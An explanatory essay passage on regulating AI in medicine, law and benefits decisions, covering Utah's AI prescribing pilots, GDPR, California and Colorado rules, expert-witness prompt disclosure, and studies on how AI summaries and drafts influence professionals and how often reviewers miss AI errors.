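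One assumption is that later patients resemble the earlier ones. Early volunteers for an app may be younger and healthier than later users, and Utah's office acknowledges that it does not know how Doctronic's users differ from other patients. The number of relevant cases may also be much smaller than the total. If five of Nolla's first 100 patients had a condition that should stop the prescription and the AI caught all five, it would meet the state's standard of no missed hard stops. Yet a system that misses 45% of such conditions would still catch five in a row about one time in 20.

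The cases also have to be independent. One AI system may repeat the same mistake for every patient who takes a particular pair of drugs, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. If none of the first 500 patients takes both drugs, the mistake won't appear in the record, and the regulator can't use that record to judge how the system handles the combination.

Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error, but studies of missed errors suggest that they may not. If they notice only half, the limits double, to about 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500.

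Sampling in the final phase can reveal that a system has become generally worse, but it offers little protection to an individual patient, who may have taken the drug before a doctor checks the prescription. If the AI makes five serious errors in a month, a doctor who checks a random 10% of prescriptions has a 41% chance of seeing at least one. At 5%, the bottom of Doctronic's range, the chance is 23%. The AI would have to make 29 errors for the 10% sample to have a 95% chance of including one.

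### Rare but grave harms

To rule out the AI making errors that kill more than one patient in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 cases without such a death, and Utah's pilots relax review long before that. Keeping the AI away from cases where such an error is possible protects patients better. Even a 3% error rate might be tolerable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but not for a drug that can stop the heart.

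In its memorandum, the office proposed changes in this direction, including removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, patients would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any "yes" would go to a doctor. The first supply would last only 30 days, the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90, and current laboratory results would have to be on file. HealthDay reported in November that the state had dropped two drugs from the list.

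These proposals are sensible, but they undermine part of the office's reasoning. The office had argued that full medical records would do little to improve safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It then asked for laboratory results for several drugs on the list.

AI is much harder to test on tenants' appeals than on acne prescriptions, partly because the files vary more. To build a record of 500 appeals, a legal aid office would have to check each one fully, which would take more than 1,000 hours, or over 12 weeks of full-time work for two lawyers. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 0.6%. An office with 70 appeals a week handles 3,640 a year, so at that rate about 22 tenants a year could lose a good case because of the AI.

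A narrower task, such as working out appeal deadlines, would be easier to test. The office could try the AI on several hundred closed files for which the staff already know the right deadline. That would put no tenant at risk, and the staff could include plenty of difficult cases, such as letters that arrived late.

### AI alone, professionals alone and both together

The case for review also depends on how much the reviewer adds. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), 92 doctors answered written cases about how to manage a patient. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual resources. But GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so the doctors did not measurably improve on the AI's performance on these cases.

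Real patients are harder for AI than complete written cases, because somebody first has to find out what is wrong with them. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Given the full description, the AI models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who discussed the same situation with the same models identified one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Those using the models often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The models are old, and Doctronic's system asks a fixed set of questions, which should help. Still, tests on complete written cases do not show how well an AI works when patients have to describe their own symptoms.

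Doctronic's proposal cites a study that compared AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. Experts who examined the mismatched cases preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of them. Both Doctronic founders co-wrote the study. Nolla reports over 96% agreement with doctors in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. These figures come from companies that stand to profit, and agreement with a doctor does not guarantee a good outcome for the patient.

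The evidence is better for professionals who work with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where an AI tool warned some clinicians of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool. The study did not find a significant improvement in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

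A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested whether AI could safely reduce review. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, the software rated each scan's risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that this cut the reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. Gommers and colleagues (2026) later found that cancers appearing between screenings, a sign of what screening had missed, were no more common in the AI group. The trial included more than 100,000 women and followed them for two years, which makes it far stronger evidence than Utah has. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports moving reviewers towards the riskiest cases and doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the others.

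### Who is liable

A prescription from Nolla's AI carries a clinician's name even though no clinician wrote it. Utah has agreed not to discipline clinicians who only provide their names for Doctronic's renewals and do not deal with the patient. Pharmacists therefore can no longer assume, as they normally would, that the name means someone has taken responsibility for the decision. They can see that the prescription came from an AI, because both pilots require a notice saying so.

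Doctronic's terms of service originally said the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The agreement also leaves patients free to sue, and Holland & Knight finds no liability shield in the newer agreements. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, notes that courts have not yet decided whether the company would bear the responsibility a doctor normally has. An injured patient could spend years finding out, but the state could settle the question in advance by making a company accept the same liability as a doctor before it issues prescriptions.

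Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, would go further and license the AI itself against common standards. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills on the subject, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A licence could require harder tests than a pilot does, but it would not give patients anyone to sue if the AI harmed them.

### Changes after approval

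Patients may not be using the same system a year after it passes a test. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and Pavelle hopes to add injected drugs. Nolla's medical adviser would like to treat patients from the age of 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

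None of these changes is necessarily bad, and a less cautious system would spare some patients a needless wait. But the doctors' agreement rate was measured on the cautious version, and nobody tested the system on the cases where that version withheld approval. Utah asks applicants for a plan to return to an earlier phase if performance worsens, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. Such a plan addresses a decline after it has begun. The state could also require a company to rerun past cases through each new version before release, which should be practical because Doctronic must log every decision. New drugs or younger patients would need another period of full review, because the past cases include neither.

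### Who receives the unreviewed service

Cheap AI could leave wealthier people with doctors and lawyers while everyone else gets software that nobody checks. For example, a patient's regular doctor may take their blood pressure before renewing a prescription. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's AI cannot do this, even when it renews a drug for high blood pressure.

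Supporters reply that health care is already unequal, and that a ban would mostly hurt people who have no doctor. At $4, the price given in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a renewal may keep a patient from running out of a drug. Doctronic's patients can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The reply that AI is better than nothing is convincing only while the AI serves people who would otherwise go without care. If a clinic closes because an app is cheaper, its patients lose a doctor, and the app should be compared with that doctor. The people worst off may not benefit either, since they need a phone, an identity document and enough confidence to describe their symptoms in writing. Utah's office plans to measure effects on particular groups of patients in later phases, but it would be better to start in the first phase, while doctors still see every case and can tell whether the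 AI makes more mistakes with some patients than with others.

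## Whether AI preparation becomes the decision

In most organisations that use AI on serious cases, the AI prepares the case and a person decides, though Utah's pilots may eventually let AI act alone. But the person may know the case mainly through what the AI prepared. Suppose the June letter in the tenant's file shows that she reported a change in her income on time. The AI's summary mentions the letter in half a line on the second page, and the caseworker turns down her appeal. If the summary had opened with the letter, the caseworker might have restored the benefit.

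Some people would say that the caseworker made this decision, because they had all 60 pages and were free to disagree. Others would say that the AI made part of it by determining what the caseworker noticed. One way to find out is to change the preparation, keep the file the same, and see whether the outcome changes. Few legal tests use this method. Most depend instead on how closely the decision-maker follows the AI, how carefully a human reviews its output, or what kind of output it is.

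### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which a disability benefit claim nearly always contains.

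The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

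The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Three conditions had to be met. First, there must be a decision, and the judges considered that concept broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person, which it did because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low.

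The judges also considered what would happen if the score counted only as a "preparatory act". SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not decided anything. The bank would have made the decision but generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score, so OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either. Treating the score as a decision means SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions to produce it, whether or not anyone complains. The judges left it to the German court to determine whether German law provided one.

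It is unclear how far the judgment extends beyond credit scores. The judges did not say how often a decision-maker must follow an output before they "draw strongly" on it, and a refusal in almost all cases is an extreme example. Part of their reasoning depended on there being three parties. An agency that runs its own AI and makes its own decisions can be asked to explain both, so the gap in protection is smaller. Still, a caseworker who follows an AI's estimate of an appeal's chances in nearly every case is in much the same position as the bank. It is harder to apply the judgment to a summary because a summary may contain no conclusion to follow. The AI Act's test of material influence covers more, since an output can affect the substance of a decision without determining it.

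A separate part of the EU's Digital Omnibus package would amend several GDPR rules. In *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns that people could keep their formal rights but find them harder to use. The member states approved their position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

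### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), has written rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, as the agency explains in its replies to public comments, CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*. A business avoids the rules if a human is involved in the decision, and National Law Review lists what that person must do:

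1. Know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. Review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. Have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second requirement matters most. If Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, they could not have analysed anything, so their signatures would not count as human involvement. The words "any other information" suggest that carefully reading an AI summary is not enough when the original file contains something relevant. But the definition does not require the reviewer to search for what the AI left out.

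An earlier CPPA draft would have covered many more systems, because it included technology whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. This was close to the SCHUFA test. The final rules don't cover a lender whose loan officer studies each application properly, even if she ends up following the score almost every time.

There is a reasonable argument for the narrower version. An officer may agree with a score because it is right, and a business that pays for real review should get some credit for it. But even a careful review may not be independent, because an officer can study an application for an hour and still let the score at the top influence how they read all of it.

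The rules cover only decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare that are made by businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law. They would not cover the tenant's benefits agency.

### Colorado's test of influence on the outcome

Careful human review does not exempt an AI system from Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the bill was signed on 14 May 2026 and replaced a broader 2024 act that never took effect, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions that materially affect someone's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services and benefits, or the terms of that access. Most organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt.

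Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) describes a two-part trigger. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must influence the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that there is "no categorical human-review exception". It adds that most outputs will meet the test in practice, because an employer would have no reason to use a tool that made no difference.

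The law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This exclusion is a version of the task view, and it assumes that a summary is much less likely than a score to change the result.

The three laws differ in how they treat an employer who receives 200 applications for a job and uses AI in one of three ways. The entries marked "probably" depend on interpretations of the laws that no court has yet confirmed.

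| Use of AI | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks all 200; a manager reads the top 20 and the other 180 get automatic rejections | Probably covered for the 180 | Covered for the 180 | Covered for all 200 |
| Scores all 200; a manager reads every application and may overrule the score | Probably not covered, unless the manager nearly always follows the score | Not covered if the manager meets the three requirements | Covered if the score influences the outcome |
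| Summarises all 200 without scores; a manager reads the summaries and applications | Probably not covered | Not covered if the manager meets the three requirements | Excluded if the tool does nothing else |

In the first row, the ranking is preparation for the manager's decision on the 20 applicants whose files the manager reads, but it is the final decision on the other 180, because no one considers them afterwards. Similarly, if the caseworker reads only the 15 pages of letters that the AI picked from a file, the AI's selection excludes the other 45 from consideration.

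*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the thresholds in California and Colorado "vastly different", although both sets of rules take effect on the same day. If a company hires in both states, the same tool could be regulated in one and not the other, depending on how carefully managers read the tool's output.

Colorado also requires the organisation to describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days of a bad result. The person affected may then correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a trained human with power to override the result to reconsider it without deferring to the output. People cannot demand correction of opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could therefore correct a wrong employment date but not the low score the AI derived from it, though a careful reviewer should then give that score little weight.

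The details are still unsettled. Colorado's interim draft rules of 6 October presume that some outputs materially influence a decision. A presumption helps applicants, who have no way of proving how much a manager relied on a ranking. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, that the draft should be narrowed to match the statute. The group also wants at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. The AI company xAI is challenging the law, and a federal court has temporarily barred the state's attorney general from starting enforcement.

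### AI that chose an expert's documents

A lawsuit over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, raised the question of AI's role in selecting evidence. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell companies and hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, as an expert witness. Shell had handed over far more documents than she could read, so her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter them. The model returned lists of document numbers. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve" to find whatever could be relevant to a question. She then wrote her report from the documents selected this way.

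Shell asked for the AI prompts, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026), he reasoned that narrowing the documents to a subset was part of the expert's method, which the other side may examine. The foundation argued that she had used only "search terms" and that it had already produced them, but Kaurov's own declaration mentioned prompts. The foundation also relied on an agreement that protected the experts' notes and drafts, but Farrish found that it did not clearly cover prompts.

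District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November and gave another reason for it, as Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports. The federal rules require an expert's report to state the basis for her opinions. Oliver held that this basis includes the prompts used to decide which documents she reviews, so they must be disclosed with the report. The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply, but it may not be able to do so fully. It told Shell in 2025 that no experimental prompts had been stored.

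Critics of the May order compared the filtering to a keyword search or an assistant's preliminary research. Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) found little precedent for treating the filtering differently, and pointed out that the order could expose any AI-assisted step, even one used only to discard documents. The keyword comparison is imperfect because anyone can repeat a search for "sea level" and see why it missed a memo that says "flooding", while a language model may discard the same memo for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, particularly without the prompt. National Law Review's *The New Litigation Metadata* (2026) argued before Oliver's ruling that AI can become part of an expert's method without writing any of the expert's report.

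A federal judge in Nevada reached a different result in September. In *Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*, a civil rights case about a man's detention, the plaintiff's expert had used AI to research and draft his report. A magistrate ordered the release of the whole 40-page log of his AI use. Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026) explains that Judge Anne Traum protected the prompts because a question is not something an expert can "consider". But she ordered the release of the AI's case summaries because the expert had consulted them in reaching his opinion.

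The two rulings conflict on prompts, but the prompts had different functions. The Connecticut prompts determined which evidence the expert would see, while some of the Nevada prompts were requests for help with matters such as the opposing expert's qualifications. Traum's treatment of the summaries also supports the view that prepared material can shape an expert's opinion even when used only for reference.

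Both judges decided what the other side could inspect. Neither found that the AI had formed the expert's opinion, and their orders do not bind a benefits agency. But their reasoning suggests that a caseworker who uses AI to select letters should save the instruction, the model version and the list of rejected letters. The tenant's adviser could then see that the agency had asked the AI for "evidence of undeclared income" but never for evidence that the tenant had declared it.

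### Recommendations and rankings

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) studied 528 people who chose job candidates in 1,526 hiring scenarios covering 16 occupations. The candidates' names and memberships, such as a student group, signalled whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, while the main résumés were kept comparable in quality. Some participants saw no AI recommendations, while others saw simulated AI recommendations that were either neutral or favoured a particular race.

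Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favored one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. The candidates were comparable, so the shift came from the recommendations. Some participants followed the bias even though they rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant, so asking staff whether the AI influenced them is not a reliable check.

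The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake. A manager who will work with the new employee may examine the candidates more carefully. People are also easier to influence when candidates are equally good than when one is clearly better. But close cases are common in hiring and in benefit appeals, and in those cases a small influence can change the result.

The order of documents can influence a reader's judgment even without a recommendation. *The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates with a mock search engine and could open any result. The researchers changed only the order of the results, putting pages that favoured one candidate first, and this could shift voters' preferences by 20% or more. About half of the participants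 were judging an Australian election they probably knew little about, which may have made them easier to sway. A caseworker opening an unfamiliar file also knows little about the tenant but, unlike the participants, has a duty to keep reading.

People making real decisions do not always follow a computer's assessment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment before deciding whether to release someone who had just been arrested. Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed about 1,900 cases and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge also had information about the arrest and heard from lawyers, whereas the people in the hiring experiment had little besides the résumés. This suggests that an AI's influence depends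 heavily on what else the decision-maker sees, and that an AI has more influence when it provides all the information about a case than when it only adds a score.

### Drafts

An AI draft can influence a professional even when the AI gives them no recommendation. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, asked six cancer doctors to answer questions from simulated patients, first by writing their own replies and later by editing GPT-4 drafts. The median length was 34 words for the doctors' own replies, 169 for the GPT-4 drafts, and 160 for the edited versions.

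The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the replies the doctors wrote alone. GPT-4's drafts contained more explanation and advice on managing symptoms at home, while the doctors were more likely to tell the patient directly to come in. Some of the added explanation was probably useful, and patients may well prefer the longer replies. But a doctor who would have written "come in today" may leave that instruction out when editing a draft, or the patient may miss it among six sentences of reasonable advice. The study included only six doctors and used invented patients, so it provides little evidence of how often this would happen in a clinic.

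Drafting with AI can also change what the writer believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. This group wrote more in favour of that side than people without the assistant, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it.

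Many people have no firm opinion on the subject. A caseworker who has read the file and concluded that the tenant is entitled to her benefit is unlikely to change their mind because of a few suggested phrases. The risk is greater if the AI drafts a refusal before the caseworker has reached a conclusion. The caseworker then needs a reason to depart from a finished letter, when they should have needed a reason to refuse the benefit.

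### Summaries

AI summaries do not reliably keep the balance of the original, which makes Colorado's exclusion for summaries harder to defend. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Several models turned limited findings into broader claims in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. For example, "the drug helped the patients in this trial" might become "the drug helps patients". The odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times higher in AI summaries than in human ones.

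Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries much closer to a caseworker's. He took a London council's care records for 617 older people, created a second version of each with the gender reversed, and had AI models summarise both. Google's Gemma model described men's physical and mental health needs more prominently and in stronger terms than those of women with otherwise identical records. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Each summary could be accurate line by line, and someone who read only one would have nothing to compare it with. If a council sets the amount of care according to need, a woman could receive less because her summary emphasises how well she manages.

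These models are several generations old, and current ones may summarise better. Because the models differed, it makes more sense to test a particular product than to trust or ban all AI summaries. A greater limitation is that neither study included anyone making a decision. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) did, using online shopping. People were 32% more likely to say they would buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The experiment was small and involved inexpensive purchases, so the figure is unlikely to be the same for disability benefits. Still, it shows that a summary can alter a choice without recommending anything, so a blanket exemption for summaries is hard to justify where the reader does not also see the source.

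### Forming a view first

If seeing the AI's view first is the problem, the person deciding could write down their own view before seeing it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether defendants in short written cases were guilty. Incorrect AI advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

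In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with advice from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, and the extra step did not slow them down. But they resisted the advice whether it was right or wrong, so their greater independence is useful only if their own judgment is good. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

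If the agency allows the time, the caseworker on the tenant's appeal could read the 60 pages and write two sentences on the likely result before opening the AI's analysis. This method has little effect on selection, because people cannot form a view of a letter they have not seen.

If the file has 2,000 pages, the caseworker could instead list what it should contain before looking at the AI's selection. For a stopped benefit, the list would include the decision letter, proof of when the tenant received it, medical evidence for each condition and her reports of any change in income. If the selection has no report of a change in income, the caseworker knows to search the file for one. Nobody seems to have tested such lists against AI selections, but they take only a few minutes to write. They would not help the caseworker find a document that no one could have expected.

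Wilson and colleagues found that when participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening, they became up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype. An employer could use such a test cheaply, though its effect is small compared with that of a biased AI.

### Sampling what the AI left out

Lawyers who use software to search large collections of documents sometimes check a random sample of the rejected ones, which is called an elusion test. Suppose the AI selects 200 of the 2,000 pages and the caseworker reads a random 100 of the remaining 1,800, which takes over three hours. Even if none of those 100 matters, as many as about 50 of the rejected pages could, at 95% confidence.

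Sampling rejected pages protects a single case even less. If one rejected page would win the appeal, a random sample of 100 has a 5.6% chance of including it. Sampling works better for finding out, over many files, whether a tool tends to drop a certain kind of evidence, such as handwritten letters. The agency can then have a person review all handwritten letters.

A directed check helps an individual tenant more. The caseworker could open every rejected page that another letter mentions, along with everything dated in the month before the benefit stopped. With only 60 pages, the caseworker can skip these checks and read everything.

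The agency could also have the AI prepare the file twice, once to support restoring the benefit and once to support stopping it. Any letter that appears in only one version is worth checking carefully. However, both versions may omit the same letter, especially if the AI could not read the scan, and the caseworker now has to avoid being swayed by two persuasive texts.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

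To check whether AI preparation has become the decision, an agency can use closed files to test what caseworkers would have decided with different preparation. Agreement rates and override counts can't answer this, because a caseworker who agrees with the AI in 98% of appeals may be copying it, or both may be right.

A benefits agency could test whether AI summaries influence its decisions by giving each caseworker one of three versions of several hundred old appeals: the full file alone, the full file with an accurate summary that opens with the evidence for the tenant, or the full file with an equally accurate summary that opens with the evidence against the tenant. If caseworkers restore the benefit equally often with both summaries, the summaries are only preparation. If they restore it in 40% of cases with one summary and 30% with the other, the order of the evidence has changed the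 outcome of one appeal in ten.

To detect a difference of that size reliably, the agency would need about 350 decisions for each of the two summaries, and more if each caseworker handles many files, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. It also needs the group without AI to see whether each summary changes the result, and in which direction. A panel that has read every page should settle the right answer for each file beforehand, because a summary that changes many decisions might be correcting mistakes that caseworkers make on their own, which would be a reason to keep it.

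The agency should run the test under ordinary working conditions, since caseworkers who know they are being studied will probably open more of the originals. Varying the time allowed would be especially informative. If the two summaries lead to different results when caseworkers have 20 minutes but not when they have two hours, the agency can keep its summaries as long as it gives them two hours.

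## Whether qualified reviewers catch AI errors

Requiring qualified people to review AI output works only if they notice its errors. Researchers can test whether they do by adding errors to AI output and counting how many the reviewers correct. Most of these experiments have involved doctors, who often missed the errors, including dangerous ones.

One common reason reviewers miss AI errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against their own better judgement. Tiredness and haste also contribute, and can just as easily make a doctor overlook a mistake in a colleague's letter.

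### Doctors and faulty advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to edit and send AI-written replies to 18 messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on Covid vaccination
- no mention of the urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

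PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, so others edited a draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

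The sample was small, and no group wrote replies without AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether these doctors would have sent fewer dangerous replies on their own.

Training does not seem to be enough to make reviewers catch AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

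Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received altered advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, which was optional, according to NEJM Clinician. The second group still had sound advice in three of its six cases, so its average probably understates the harm in the other three. The doctors also had more than 12 minutes for each case, far longer than many reviewers get.

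Reviewers do much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who took part in the conversation can check the notes against memory, but a doctor answering a stranger's message or a caseworker reading a summary of a tenant's file cannot.

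There is also some evidence that doctors at work do not simply copy AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. It found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. But we can infer little from this about how often the specialists would catch an error, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot was usually right.

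### Errors that are hard to see in a draft

If the AI's timeline gives the wrong date for the tenant's decision letter, her adviser can find the error by opening the letter, but if it leaves out the June letter, nothing on the page looks wrong. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the AI rules in New York's courts, calls these errors of commission and omission. He argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal an omission even in principle, and that the reviewer has to redo the work. That goes slightly too far, since an adviser who lists in advance what the file should contain may notice that a report of income is missing.

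Software developers face the same difficulty when AI-written code lacks a necessary security check. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which participants programmed with an AI assistant. In one session, the AI wrote code that let users change their profile but did not verify the identity they sent, so anyone could have edited anyone else's account. That participant saw the flaw at once. Another asked the AI about further security concerns, and it named one the participant had not considered. The other 12 did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

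Some errors of commission are also hard to see. A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that the AI tools built into two leading legal databases often cited real cases for principles those cases did not support. A reviewer who only confirms that the case exists will miss this error.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish researchers gave AI models the written exam for members of the country's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. None of the models produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right law, but the expert jury at first thought the judgments looked valid. The experts found the faults when they read closely, so the result casts more doubt on quick checks than on expert review.

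These studies do not report how often lawyers catch AI errors. Williams found that existing research measures how often particular legal tools fail, but not how severe the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Comparable figures for accountants are also hard to find. An accountant may have to recalculate a forecast to discover that someone added customer returns to sales instead of subtracting them.

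### Invented citations in court filings

Courts keep finding citations to cases that do not exist, even though these should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer can look each one up in a legal database. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

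The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported a list of 129 cases around May 2025. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. That is an average of about 120 new cases a month.

In the best-known English case, a law centre and a very junior barrister represented a claimant suing the London Borough of Haringey. The claimant's court papers cited five cases that did not exist, which the solicitors called "minor citation errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the judge referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, though he could not establish that AI was to blame.

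Two senior judges then heard the matter together with a separate case against Qatar National Bank. In the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), they decided not to start contempt proceedings against the two lawyers. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), the judges also said that the heads of barristers' chambers and the partners of law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI, and that courts will ask in future cases whether they did.

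Senior professionals can also miss AI errors. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes how a King's Counsel (a senior barrister) apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria in Australia for citing invented judgments in a murder case.

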